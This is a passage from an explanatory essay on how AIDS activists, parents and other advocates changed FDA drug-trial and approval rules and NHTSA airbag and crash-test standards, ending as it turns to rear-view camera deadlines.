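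Within about a week of the protest, the FDA announced that companies could apply for approval after Phase II for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The protest was probably not decisive, since an agency is unlikely to write such a rule in a week and a White House task force on deregulation, chaired by Vice President George Bush, had urged the change. Representative Ted Weiss, who chaired a House subcommittee, said the rule restated what the FDA could already do. It is more certain that the protest got activists heard.

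### Patients who learned to argue about trials

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes how AIDS activists learned to argue about technical questions that protests could not settle, such as how many patients a study needed. These activists acquired lay expertise, meaning technical competence that people without formal credentials gain and get experts to recognize.

Mark Harrington of ACT UP/New York had studied German art and film. He stayed up one night listing the scientific and bureaucratic words he didn't know, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, a San Francisco activist, took home a foot-high stack of papers about one drug and had to read it about ten times before she understood any of it. Researchers did not automatically respect such efforts. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student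 for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to his research group, but he later considered Harrington an important contributor.

To make researchers negotiate, activists needed both knowledge and a claim to represent the patients whom trials needed as participants. Patients who distrusted a trial could stay away, or join and secretly break its rules. Activists claimed to know what patients would accept, which made them useful to researchers who wanted to finish their trials. Their claim to represent patients was open to challenge, since the leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, educated men. "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists," said Michelle Roland, a former member of ACT UP/San Francisco.

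The activists' arguments were strongest when fairness and good science supported the same demand. They said, for example, that people who injected drugs deserved access to experimental treatment, and that trials without them could not show how a medicine would affect them. According to The Nation, AZT's makers had not tested it on people who injected drugs, many of whom then tolerated it badly. Activists made the same two arguments against excluding women.

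Activists also joined an existing dispute over how to design drug trials. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale physician, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients under tightly controlled conditions, from "pragmatic" ones, which accept the variety of ordinary medical practice. Fastidious trials are better at isolating a drug's effect, while pragmatic trials are better at predicting what will happen when doctors prescribe it. Activists found the distinction in a textbook and sided with the pragmatic approach.

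Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist, had a viral eye infection and wanted to join a trial of a drug that he hoped would keep him from going blind. The researchers' rules excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the infection, which might have biased the results. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said shortly before he died in 1989. His roommate had put off treatment altogether to remain eligible for a better trial later.

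Some government statisticians agreed with the activists. Susan Ellenberg, who headed biostatistics at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), organized a conference on trial design in November 1989 and then a working group that included activists. In July 1990 NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, announced that activists would sit on every committee of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, the government-funded network that ran many of the trials.

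According to Epstein, the activists helped to win broader entry rules for trials, more varied participants and permission for participants to take other medicines. But he notes that cancer researchers had already made many of the same changes. Statisticians who moved from cancer to AIDS research might have introduced them anyway, so the activists may have only sped them up.

### What it took to change one rule

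The rule on other medicines mattered because many people with AIDS died of a form of pneumonia. By 1989, private doctors routinely prescribed drugs to prevent it, but some federal trials had still denied them to participants, according to ACT UP/New York's *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda* (1989).

Suppose researchers assign 500 people to a new antiviral drug and 500 to a placebo, and ban preventive medicine. If 20% of the placebo group die within a year and the drug halves that risk, 100 people die on the placebo and 50 on the drug.

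Now suppose that the researchers lift the ban, and 60% of each group take a preventive medicine that lowers their risk from 20% to 10%. The death rate on the placebo becomes

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%

If the new drug still halves everyone's risk, the rate in the group taking it is 7%. The preventive medicine doesn't bias the comparison, because random assignment has spread its use evenly between the groups. The medicine also saves 45 lives during the trial, 30 in the placebo group and 15 in the new-drug group.

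With this change, the researchers see 70 deaths on the placebo and 35 on the drug, and having fewer deaths to compare makes them less certain of the result. To see as many deaths as before, they would need about 714 people in each group instead of 500. Humane trials therefore had to be larger or longer, unless researchers found something other than deaths to count.

### Parallel track and the release of ddI

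Even a generous trial could take only a fraction of the people who wanted a drug. ACT UP/New York estimated in 1989 that about 7,000 Americans had ever joined an AIDS trial, less than 0.5% of those with HIV. The FDA already had a program for giving unapproved drugs to desperately ill patients, but activists complained that it required almost as much evidence as full approval.

ACT UP proposed a "parallel track" in which companies would give a drug to people who could not join its Phase II trial, once Phase I had established a tolerably safe dose and some sign of benefit. In a joint statement in August 1989, 15 organizations specified who should qualify, including people for whom the standard treatment did not work, people too sick for a trial and people who lived too far from one.

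Fauci at first shared most researchers' view that early access would draw people away from the trials, since few would risk getting a placebo if they could be sure of getting the drug. He changed his mind in discussions with activists. If the parallel track took only people who could not join a trial, it would not compete for participants. It might even improve the trials, because people who had joined only to get the drug were often breaking the rules. In June 1989 he publicly endorsed the parallel track without first consulting the FDA or most of his own researchers.

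The first candidate was ddI, a chemical relative of AZT made by Bristol-Myers. The company and the FDA wanted a narrow release, while activists wanted the drug available to anyone who accepted the risk. At a meeting in New York in late July, they agreed to release it to people with "no other options" and spent the next two months defining the phrase. Levi reports that normally only the FDA and the drug's maker would have taken part in such talks.

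On September 28, 1989, the government announced three clinical trials of ddI for 2,600 patients. It also announced a program that would give the drug free to people who could not join a trial and who either could not tolerate AZT or were getting sicker despite it. The free program filled quickly, while the trials enrolled slowly. By November some researchers were saying publicly that early access was undermining the trials. Activists answered that the trial network had been slow to enroll patients before ddI, and Bristol-Myers said its records showed that people were following the eligibility rules.

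Nobody could settle the dispute because nobody had set up a way to evaluate the program. The comparison was also confounded, since the free program had started before the trials and the trials had especially strict entry rules, so enrollment would likely have been slow anyway. The National Academies point to a different failure, that the program shut out almost all poor people. Bristol-Myers gave away the drug, but patients or their insurers had to pay for doctors' visits and laboratory tests.

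### Counting cells instead of deaths

Giving patients access to a drug outside a trial did not settle when a company could sell it. Researchers could help answer that question sooner by using a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or clinical measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For AIDS, the leading candidate was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A change in the count shows up within weeks, whereas a difference in deaths may take years to appear.

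A surrogate is useful only if a drug that improves it also improves the real outcome. Blood pressure had proved a useful surrogate, because drugs that lowered it also reduced strokes. But in a trial of people who had survived heart attacks, two drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats and yet caused sudden deaths. A surrogate can also miss a real benefit. In another disease, interferon protected patients from dangerous infections without improving the laboratory measure of their immune cells.

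The FDA approved ddI in 1991 based on CD4 counts. In a trial of people who had already taken AZT, counts rose by about 15 cells per cubic millimeter after eight weeks in those who switched to ddI and kept falling in those who stayed on AZT. The gain was small, since a healthy adult has at least 500. A year later, the same trial showed that people who switched were less likely to get sicker.

In 1992 the FDA turned this approach into a general rule, accelerated approval. For serious diseases, the agency could approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company had to run further trials to confirm it. The rule lowered the standard of proof for approval and left part of the proof until after patients were already buying the drug.

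The next drug, Roche's ddC, exposed the weakness of the second change. Harrington (1996) calls the evidence for ddC flimsy. In the only solid study, twice as many people died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, based on hints from a trial that had split its patients into six small groups. According to Harrington, Roche never ran the follow-up studies it had promised. In 1993 a government trial found no advantage in adding ddC for people who had already taken AZT.

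CD4 counts also came into doubt. Researchers followed 1,637 people with HIV, most for more than four years. Those who started AZT at once lost CD4 cells more slowly than those who waited, but they did not live significantly longer. In the group that waited, 51 of 547 people died, compared with 47 of 549 and 46 of 541 in the two groups that started at once on different doses.

### The activists who asked for more evidence

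In 1992 Harrington and others left ACT UP/New York to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which concentrated on research. Its members came to believe that activists, including themselves, had helped create a system in which patients could get new drugs but could not find out whether to take them.

They also criticized the parallel track. About 16,000 people had received ddI outside the trials. Harrington argues that a much larger trial would have made the parallel track unnecessary and given the answer in six months instead of three years.

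Larger trials can produce answers sooner. If researchers need to see 180 people die or get sicker before they can tell two drugs apart, and 1% of participants do so each month, a trial of 500 people produces five such events a month and takes three years. A trial of 3,000 produces 30 a month and takes six months. Size matters even more if a drug's benefit is modest. According to an article published by the Treatment Action Group, researchers had designed their trials to find a "penicillin for AIDS" and so could not detect smaller gains that might add up.

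It is less clear that thousands of people would have joined the trial Harrington proposed. Most of those who took ddI through the early program had already found AZT intolerable or useless, and a trial would have assigned some of them to stay on AZT or take something other than ddI. Harrington's proposal depends on their accepting that risk to get an answer about ddI. A trial that admitted more kinds of patients and gave everyone ddI, at different doses, might have attracted them, but it would have shown only which dose was better.

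The argument became public in June 1994, when TAG and three other AIDS organizations asked the FDA not to invite Roche to apply yet for accelerated approval of saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Roche was already preparing its application, although fewer than 300 people had taken the drug, and for less than six months. The groups feared that if Roche could sell saquinavir on so little evidence, no competitor would run a better trial.

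Other activists were furious. *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) describes the clash as one between a person's right to get a reasonably safe drug quickly and the same person's right to know how well it works. In *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America's Drug Constitution*, Grossman considers this the deepest division in the movement. At an FDA hearing that September, speakers attacked TAG for two days.

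TAG failed to persuade most of the audience, but it did win changes in the trials. Roche doubled one of its main studies from 1,500 to 3,000 people. Abbott adopted a design from TAG for its protease inhibitor, ritonavir. Researchers assigned people with advanced AIDS to ritonavir or a placebo, and everyone could also take any of the older drugs. Activists had long demanded that tr`participants be allowed to take other medicines, and this design combined that freedom with a placebo group and deaths as an endpoint. In February 1996 Abbott reported that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months, and the FDA gave it full approval almost immediately.

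Epstein records that in 1988 ACT UP called any placebo unethical for seriously ill people, but that by the mid-1990s nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos where no treatment was known to work. Many described their earlier position as naive.

The outcome only partly vindicated TAG. Saquinavir, the drug whose early approval it had opposed, also prolonged life when people with advanced disease took it with an older drug, so a delay would have harmed some of them. Merck's indinavir won accelerated approval on surrogate data a few weeks after ritonavir and proved effective. Surrogates worked better for these drugs because the drugs' effects were much larger. The amount of HIV in many patients' blood fell by 99% or more.

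### Eteplirsen and AMX0035

Patients with other diseases could use the new rules and follow the example AIDS activists had set in winning them. Two later campaigns concerned drugs with much smaller effects.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Their muscles waste away because they make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibers. Most stop walking by their early teens and die as young adults. Sarepta, a biotechnology company, developed eteplirsen to restore some dystrophin in the roughly 13% of patients with suitable mutations.

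Its main study had 12 boys. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all 12 received the drug. After about three and a half years, the treated boys' dystrophin averaged 0.93% of the normal level. In a second study, the average among 12 boys rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal over 48 weeks. Sarepta also said that the boys in the first study had kept walking longer than untreated boys in medical records. FDA reviewers objected that such a comparison could mislead, because families' motivation and the quality of care affect how long a boy keeps walking.

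Parents and boys filled the FDA's advisory hearing in April 2016, and more than 50 people spoke in the public session. The panel still voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not meet the standard for accelerated approval. In September a senior FDA official, Janet Woodcock, overruled the agency's reviewers and approved the drug. She accepted the rise in dystrophin as a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit, though nobody knew whether such a small amount would help. The FDA required a confirmatory trial with a 2021 deadline, which Sarepta missed.

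AMX0035 was a treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control muscles and kills most patients within two to five years of their first symptoms. Its maker, Amylyx, ran a trial with 137 people, two-thirds of whom received the drug. Over 24 weeks, people on AMX0035 lost an average of 1.24 points a month on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities, while people on the placebo lost 1.66. By the end, the difference was about 2.3 points. A longer follow-up suggested that the drug might also add several months of life.

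An FDA panel voted 6 to 4 in March 2022 that this was not enough. ALS organizations, one of which had helped fund the trial, campaigned for approval, and in September the FDA took the unusual step of calling the panel back. When asked, Amylyx promised to withdraw the drug if a larger trial then under way failed. The panel voted 7 to 2 in favor. The FDA gave AMX0035 ordinary rather than accelerated approval that month, but justified it with the same argument about fatal diseases that AIDS activists had made.

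The larger trial followed 664 people for 48 weeks. In March 2024 Amylyx reported that those on the drug had declined as fast as those on the placebo. It announced the withdrawal the next month.

### What patients may risk, and what they may know

Gonsalves (2023), a veteran of both ACT UP and TAG, criticizes such campaigns in *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*. He accuses later groups of adopting ACT UP's demand for access to drugs without its demand for answers about whether they work. His main example is the Alzheimer's Association's support for aducanumab, which the FDA approved in 2021 on a surrogate endpoint. He does not think doctors and patients can judge a drug from their own experience. When the FDA reviewed drugs that had entered the market before companies had to prove efficacy, it judged about a third of them ineffective.

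Patients answer that they understand the uncertainty and have good reason to accept it. A rough calculation captures their argument. Let *p* be the chance that a drug works, *B* the benefit if it does and *C* the cost of taking it if it does not. On average, taking the drug is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

A 10% chance of success is enough if the possible benefit is nine times the possible harm, but the chance must be above 50% if the two are equal. A person with ALS may have much to gain and little time left to lose, so a single standard of proof for every disease would be too strict for some patients. Parents of boys with Duchenne made a similar case using a survey of 119 caregivers, published in 2014, that the parents' organization Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy worked on with researchers. The caregivers were willing to accept a serious risk to slow the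 disease, even if their child would not live longer.

This is a strong argument for letting an informed patient take an unproven drug, but a weaker one for letting a company sell it, because *C* then falls on other people too. Insurers paid about $158,000 a year for AMX0035 and far more for eteplirsen. Future patients also lose if approval removes the company's reason to finish a trial. Gonsalves calls marketing approval the only carrot the FDA has. He wants to revive the parallel track, under which patients got the drug free while the company still had to prove that it worked before selling it. Companies reply that they cannot afford to give drugs away on such a scale, which may well be true of small ones. Even Bristol-Myers had worried about the cost of ddI.

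Both groups of patients took a chance on weak evidence, but the campaigns also differed in how soon patients could learn whether the drug worked, which matters more than the quality of the first trials. Amylyx had been enrolling people in its larger trial for about a year before approval, and ALS patients learned within 18 months of approval that the drug did not work. Sarepta started its confirmatory trial of eteplirsen only years after approval, so its patients did not get a prompt answer.

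Patient groups also differ in what they demand. When Gonsalves wrote, some were supporting a bill in Congress to let companies sell drugs conditionally for up to eight years with less evidence than accelerated approval requires. The National Organization for Rare Disorders opposed the bill because it would expose patients to unsafe and ineffective medicines.

### Accelerated approval up to 2026

TAG predicted in the 1990s that the FDA would find it almost impossible to remove a drug once it was on sale. Removing Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, proved nearly as hard as TAG had predicted. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, and in 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the company contested it, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

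In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the FDA require that a company have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval. Companies must now report on their progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. These changes address the failures Harrington described with ddC, but they don't raise the initial standard of proof. In 2026 a surrogate still only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, as in the 1992 rule.

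How much protection this gives therefore depends on what the FDA does when a later trial fails to show a benefit. Sarepta had obtained accelerated approval for two drugs similar to eteplirsen, again because they raised dystrophin. In November 2025 it reported on a 96-week trial comparing both drugs with a placebo. The treated boys did not do significantly better at climbing steps, the trial's main measure. The company said that the pandemic had disrupted the trial and that it would still ask the FDA to discuss full approval.

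## Changing whose bodies are tested

AIDS activists pointed out that a drug trial cannot show how a medicine affects people it excludes. Crash tests have a similar weakness, because a car can pass with one size of dummy and still injure people of other sizes. In the United States, airbags that met the federal standard had killed at least 158 people by April 2000, including 92 children.

### Airbags and the average man

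To pass the test required for these airbags, the carmaker crashed a vehicle into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph with dummies the size of an average man in the front seats, both belted and unbelted (NHTSA, 1998). The unbelted test mattered because few people wore seat belts when NHTSA first required automatic protection; in 1983, only 14% of drivers did.

An unbelted man keeps moving at the speed the car had before the crash, so the airbag has to fill before he reaches the steering wheel or dashboard. The bag's force is greatest as it begins to inflate. It cushions a man who sits well back, but someone right next to it is hit by the cover as it bursts open or by the fabric as it unfolds.

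NHTSA investigated the deaths and reported its findings in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that changed the test. The victims had in common their closeness to the bag when it went off, rather than their size, age or sex. Eighteen were infants in rear-facing seats, which put their heads beside the dashboard. Nearly all the older children were unbelted, and most had slid forward when the driver braked. The drivers at greatest risk were mostly short women who sat near the wheel. A test with a child dummy in an ordinary seating position would probably have missed most of the danger, so the test also had to place the dummy close to the bag.

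Airbags had saved an estimated 5,303 people by March 2000, far more than they had killed, but the balance was much worse on the passenger side. By November 1996, passenger airbags had saved 164 people by NHTSA's estimate, and the agency had identified 31 crashes in which they killed a child, about one for every five people saved.

### What the parents asked for

In October 1995, Robert Sanders, a Baltimore lawyer, was driving a van that slid into another at less than 10 mph. The airbag killed his seven-year-old daughter, Alison. He founded Parents for Safer Air Bags, which petitioned NHTSA in July 1996 for stronger warnings. NHTSA ordered new labels later that year, and by the time they appeared, airbags had killed 38 children, according to Orlando Weekly (1999).

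CEI's *Govt. Deliberately Watered Down Air Bag Warnings in 1993*, a statement from a think tank that opposes much regulation, recounts that carmakers had asked years earlier for labels warning that airbags could "seriously injure" children in rear-facing seats. Two safety coalitions objected that such wording would alarm people. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who later became one of Sanders's main allies, co-chaired one of them. Both coalitions advocated for car occupants and were defending a device they had long campaigned to get.

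By 1997 the dispute was about the unbelted test, which carmakers blamed for making airbags so forceful. Senator Dirk Kempthorne of Idaho proposed a bill to abolish the test. The Auto Channel's *Parents' Group Blasts Auto Industry Over Air Bag Design* (1997) reports that Sanders's group opposed the bill. The parents wanted more tests, and in April 1998 they and three consumer organizations petitioned NHTSA to test airbags with occupants of other sizes and in other positions.

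Their petition relied on differences between manufacturers. According to Public Citizen's *Safety Advocates Urge Upgrade of Air Bag Test* (1998), eight carmakers, including Honda and Nissan, had no passenger-side deaths or severe injuries, while ten children had died in Chrysler minivans. Some makers' airbags deployed up the windshield instead of straight at the passenger. The comparison is rough, since some of the eight sold few cars in the United States, but it suggests that a car could protect an unbelted man without killing a child. Sanders said Chrysler had never tested its minivan airbags with child dummies. He was also suing the company, and the lawsuit made the carmakers wary of him.

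The Los Angeles Times' *A Father's Grief Led to Proposed New Air Bags* describes how the parents broke the deadlock in Congress. Kempthorne had cited the death of a one-year-old girl in Boise as a reason to drop the unbelted test. Sanders called the girl's father, Alan Greer, and learned that he disagreed with the senator. Greer approached senators in person in Washington, and support for Kempthorne's proposal weakened. Claybrook then suggested that both sides stop arguing about the old test and jointly ask Congress to order a new one, which it did in June 1998.

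The parents probably helped save the unbelted test and turn an overdue plan into a legal duty with a deadline. They did not put the problem on the government's agenda. The National Transportation Safety Board had called for a better test in September 1996, and NHTSA had announced plans for one that November. But NHTSA had promised a proposal for early 1997 and still had not issued it in April 1998.

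### What the 2000 rule added

The May 2000 rule kept the average male dummy and added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a one-year-old. The female dummy represents the 5th percentile, so about 95% of women are larger.

Carmakers could choose how to protect children. They could install sensors that turn off the passenger airbag when a child is in the seat, and test them with child dummies sitting, kneeling, standing and lying down. Or they could make the airbag inflate gently enough to pass a test with an unbelted child dummy placed against the dashboard. The corresponding test on the driver's side used the small female dummy, placed against the steering wheel.

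The rule also required crash tests with the female dummy. In one of them, only part of the car's front hits a barrier that gives way, so the car slows more gradually than it would against a wall. Some airbags had gone off late in such crashes, after a short driver had reached the steering wheel.

The parents wanted to keep the unbelted crash test at 30 mph, but NHTSA lowered it to 25. An occupant's energy rises with the square of speed, so an unbelted person carries about 31% less energy at 25 mph than at 30. In material that Public Citizen published, Sanders argued that "we do not have to choose," since good engineering could protect both adults in fast crashes and children near the bag. Carmakers, insurers' researchers and the National Transportation Safety Board feared that a 30 mph test would bring back more forceful bags. NHTSA was not sure who was right and gave priority to protecting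 the people airbags had been killing.

### Why the deaths fell

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed airbag deaths up to the start of that year: 180 children, 91 drivers and 13 adult passengers. By then the deaths had almost stopped, and NHTSA confirmed only two in 2007 and one in 2008. It had found no child killed by an airbag in any car of model year 2004 or later.

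The 2000 rule cannot explain most of this decline, because carmakers did not have to start complying until September 2003. Nearly 90% of the deaths occurred in cars built before the 1998 model year, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, a review of the episode. In March 1997 the agency had temporarily let carmakers replace the crash test with unbelted dummies with a sled test, which stops the vehicle quickly without crashing it. This made it easier to redesign airbags to inflate with less force. In their first 27 months on the road, 1998 models had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, compared with 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 models, a drop of 66%.

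When NHTSA proposed the change, it warned that weaker bags might fail to save an even larger number of unbelted people. That doesn't seem to have happened. *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes*, a journal article, cites several studies in which the redesigned bags protected adults about as well as the earlier ones. The looser test, which the industry had wanted, therefore probably saved children sooner than the stricter one could have.

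Parents also moved their children. NHTSA compared where children in crashes had been sitting in three states in 1995 and 2001.

| Age | In the front seat, 1995 | In the front seat, 2001 | Fall in front-seat share | Fall in airbag deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 26% | 8% | 69% | About two-thirds |
| 4–7 | 33% | 19% | 42% | About half |
| 8–12 | 39% | 35% | 10% | Small |

Deaths fell most in the age groups that moved most, which is good evidence that moving children to the back saved many of them. This does not rule out an effect from the redesign. More cars had passenger airbags in those years, so if nothing else had changed, deaths should have fallen less than the share of children riding in front did. More people also wore seat belts, and some owners at special risk had switches installed to turn the airbag off.

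The parents' group also contributed to this by asking for the warning labels. But a national education campaign, paid for largely by carmakers, suppliers and insurers, also told parents to put children in the back. Nobody has separated the effects of the labels and the campaign. The 2000 rule most plausibly removed much of the remaining risk and made protection depend less on where a child sat.

### The campaign for a female dummy

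The argument over how crash tests represent women continued despite the small female dummy from the 2000 rule. The Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices, HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy* (2025) confirms that the required frontal tests use this dummy, so the office of Senator Deb Fischer (2024) was literally wrong to complain that NHTSA had yet to use dummies that represent women. A better complaint is that the dummy may not respond to a crash as a woman's body does, because it belongs to the older Hybrid III family, whose designers scaled down a design based on a midsize man.

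NHTSA has developed a replacement, the THOR-05F, from data on female bodies. It is the same small size but has more sensors, including in the abdomen, pelvis and lower legs.

The case for requiring crash tests with female dummies depends partly on how much more danger women face than men, and estimates vary widely. Researchers at the University of Virginia reported in 2019 that belted women had 73% higher odds of serious injury than belted men in comparable frontal crashes. The gap is smaller for deaths. A 2013 NHTSA study put women's risk of death 17% above men's in similar crashes, but most of its data came from older cars. NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research*, puts the difference for people in the front seats at 18.3% in cars from model years 1960 to 2009 and 6.3% in those from 2010 to 2020.

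Fischer's office has used the older figure of 17%, and *Fischer Reintroduces She DRIVES Act to Improve Passenger Vehicle Safety* attributes all of it to outdated testing. The office has also claimed that 1,300 fewer women would die each year if their death rates matched men's. If women's risk is 17% higher, the excess accounts for about 15% of their deaths (0.17/1.17). With the newer figure of 6.3%, it accounts for about 6%. If the claim of 1,300 is based on the 17% figure, the same calculation with 6.3% gives about 530, assuming that everyone drove a recent car.

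Another reply is that men and women have different crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found in 2021 that more than 20% of the men in their crash data were in pickups, compared with less than 5% of the women. Men were also more often in the striking vehicle. In frontal crashes overall, women were about three times as likely as men to suffer a moderate injury, such as a broken bone. In similar crashes, women were still about twice as likely, so vehicle choice and crash type explain only part of the injury gap. They explain less of the gap in deaths that NHTSA found, because its studies already compare similar crashes.

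NHTSA's latest injury study found that women had higher odds than men of most moderate or worse injuries in frontal crashes. The difference was clearest for the legs, where the estimates were high. For most serious injuries to the head, chest and abdomen, the difference was not statistically significant. The risks may still differ, because serious injuries are rare and the study could have missed a real difference.

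The gap in deaths between women and men narrowed while the scaled-down dummy was the only female dummy in the required frontal test. The newer cars had the advanced airbags required by the 2000 rule and belts that limit the force on the chest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed. This record weakens the claim that women cannot be safer until NHTSA adopts the THOR-05F. It also suggests that designing for smaller bodies works. The new dummy can measure leg injuries, where a gap clearly remains.

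*Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) compared average-sized male and female dummies in rear impacts at 16 km/h, using seats from a Saab and an Audi that had protected men and women differently in real crashes. The dummies moved in noticeably different ways, and results from one could not substitute for results from the other. NHTSA is still collecting data to help decide whether it needs a dummy of an average woman.

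#### The law in late 2026

In November 2025 NHTSA published the design of the THOR-05F so that carmakers could buy the dummy and start using it. The headline of NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* was premature. The article quotes the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, saying that formal adoption was still to come, and reports that NHTSA does not expect to use the dummy in new-car testing until 2027 or 2028.

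Some of the remaining work is technical. An early version of the dummy broke in rear-seat tests, and NHTSA rebuilt its chest. In more than 570 later tests, different copies of the dummy gave consistent results. But as of its 2026 report, the agency had not finished the injury criteria, which define how much force or compression is too much. Without them, the dummy's measurements cannot be used to decide whether a vehicle passes.

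The She DRIVES Act would require NHTSA to add the THOR-05F and three other advanced dummies to its standards, with short deadlines. Fischer introduced the current version in January 2025 with cosponsors from both parties, and a Senate committee sent it to the full Senate that July. A year later it was still waiting for a vote there, according to PolicySoup's *S. 161 (119th) Bill Overview*, so carmakers have no legal duty yet to use the THOR-05F.

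### Women and minorities in drug trials

Women were missing from crash testing mainly because engineers started from a male design, but the FDA deliberately kept them out of early drug trials. After thalidomide, regulators feared harm to unborn children, and in 1977 an FDA guideline advised companies to exclude women "of childbearing potential" from Phase I and early Phase II trials. The phrase covered nearly every woman before menopause, including those who used contraception or had no male partner. The guideline made an exception for life-threatening diseases and allowed women into later trials once a drug showed some promise.

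The rule protected a possible fetus but left researchers knowing less about how drugs affect women. Companies chose doses in the early phases of testing, when they studied mostly men. Some large government-funded trials also had no women. The best-known example, the Physicians' Health Study, gave aspirin or a placebo to 22,071 male doctors and reported in the late 1980s that aspirin cut first heart attacks by 44%.

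Unlike the airbag parents, women's health advocates had allies in Congress who belonged to the affected group. The Congressional Caucus for Women's Issues asked government auditors to examine the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research. The auditors reported in 1990 that NIH had adopted a policy in 1986 of including women in studies but had hardly applied it. Within months, NIH opened an office for research on women's health.

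The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 required NIH-funded clinical research to include women and members of minority groups, and ruled out cost as a reason to exclude them. The FDA withdrew its restriction on women the same year, under pressure from groups that included AIDS activists. The Act does not cover trials that companies pay for themselves.

The campaign succeeded for women, as measured by trial participation. They made up 56% of participants in the trials of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2020. Black people made up 8%, compared with about 13% of the US population.

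Congress tried to extend the duty to companies in December 2022 by requiring them to give the FDA a diversity action plan for most late-stage trials. Each plan must set enrollment goals for different groups and explain how the company plans to meet them, but the law sets no minimum number of participants from any group. The duty begins only 180 days after the FDA publishes final guidance. The agency issued a draft in June 2024, took it off its website in January 2025 after President Trump's orders against diversity programs, and restored it under a court order. It then missed the June 2025 deadline for the final version.

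### How many participants are enough

A trial can include women and still be unable to show whether a drug works differently for them. Suppose 20% of patients on a placebo have a heart attack and a drug lowers this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level, researchers need about 900 people on the drug and 900 on the placebo.

If 20% of the participants are women, each group has 180 of them. The margin of error for women alone is then about 8 percentage points, so if they show the same 5-point benefit as everyone else, the true effect on women could be anything from a 3-point harm to a 13-point benefit.

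Suppose the researchers want to know whether the drug's effect differs by sex, and the difference they are looking for is as large as the overall effect, 5 points. If *N* is the number of participants needed to detect the overall effect and *f* is the share who are women, they need roughly

*N* / [*f*(1 − *f*)]

The same formula works for any group.

| Group's share of participants | Participants needed to detect a difference |
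|---|---|
| 50% | 7,200 |
| 20% | 11,250 |
| 8% | About 24,500 |

If the difference is half as large, all these numbers quadruple. The formula also shows why enrolling people in proportion to the population, though it might seem fair, is a poor way to study a small minority. Researchers can learn more about such a group by enrolling more of its members than its share of the population, or by combining results with other trials.

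The 1993 Act seemed to demand trials of this size. It required NIH's late-stage trials to allow a "valid analysis" of whether a treatment affects women or minorities differently. In its 1994 guidelines, NIH interpreted this to mean an unbiased analysis, not one with a high chance of detecting a difference. Researchers must design a trial to detect a difference only if earlier evidence points to one. This interpretation kept trials affordable, but it means a trial can comply with the law without establishing whether the treatment affects these groups differently.

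Finding out whether a drug works the same way in women as in men can take a large, long trial. In the Women's Health Study, 39,876 women took aspirin or a placebo for about ten years. The results, published in 2005, showed that aspirin did not reduce first heart attacks in women, though it did reduce strokes. The women took a lower dose than the male doctors had, so sex may not fully explain the difference from the men's results. Researchers can sometimes use a smaller study if they measure something closer to the drug's action. Blood tests in a fairly small number of people showed that women clear the sleeping pill zolpidem more slowly than men, and in 2013, about twenty years after the drug went on sale, the FDA halved the recommended dose for women.

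Crash tests avoid part of this problem, since engineers can test female and male dummies in the same car at the same speed and compare the readings. But researchers first have to establish which reading corresponds to a broken rib in a woman. NHTSA does this by testing the bodies of women who have died and running matched tests on the dummy.

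## Deadlines and lawsuits: parents and rear-view cameras

Before Congress ordered better airbag tests in 1998, NHTSA had let its own date for proposing them slip by more than a year. A statutory deadline takes away an agency's freedom to put other work first. But when an agency misses the deadline, it usually pays no fine and no rule takes effect, so someone has to sue to enforce the deadline.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". To decide whether a delay is unreasonable, they often use factors from a 1984 decision by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., including whether Congress set a timetable, whether health or only money is at stake, and what other work the agency would have to put aside. If the plaintiffs win, the court can order the agency to act by a certain date, but it generally leaves the content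 of the rule to the agency.

### Deaths in driveways

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a Long Island pediatrician, backed his car over his two-year-old son, Cameron, in the family's driveway and killed him. Three years later Susan Auriemma, also of Long Island, injured her three-year-old daughter in the same way. Public Citizen notes that even a driver who uses all three mirrors cannot see a zone several feet high directly behind the car.

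The blind pedestrians' campaign had lacked casualties to cite because quiet cars were still rare. Reversing cars had been killing children for decades, but NHTSA's main count of road deaths covers only public roads, and most of these crashes happen elsewhere. Kids And Cars, a group that Janette Fennell founded in the 1990s, compiled its own list of such deaths, largely from news reports. In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to collect figures on these deaths too.

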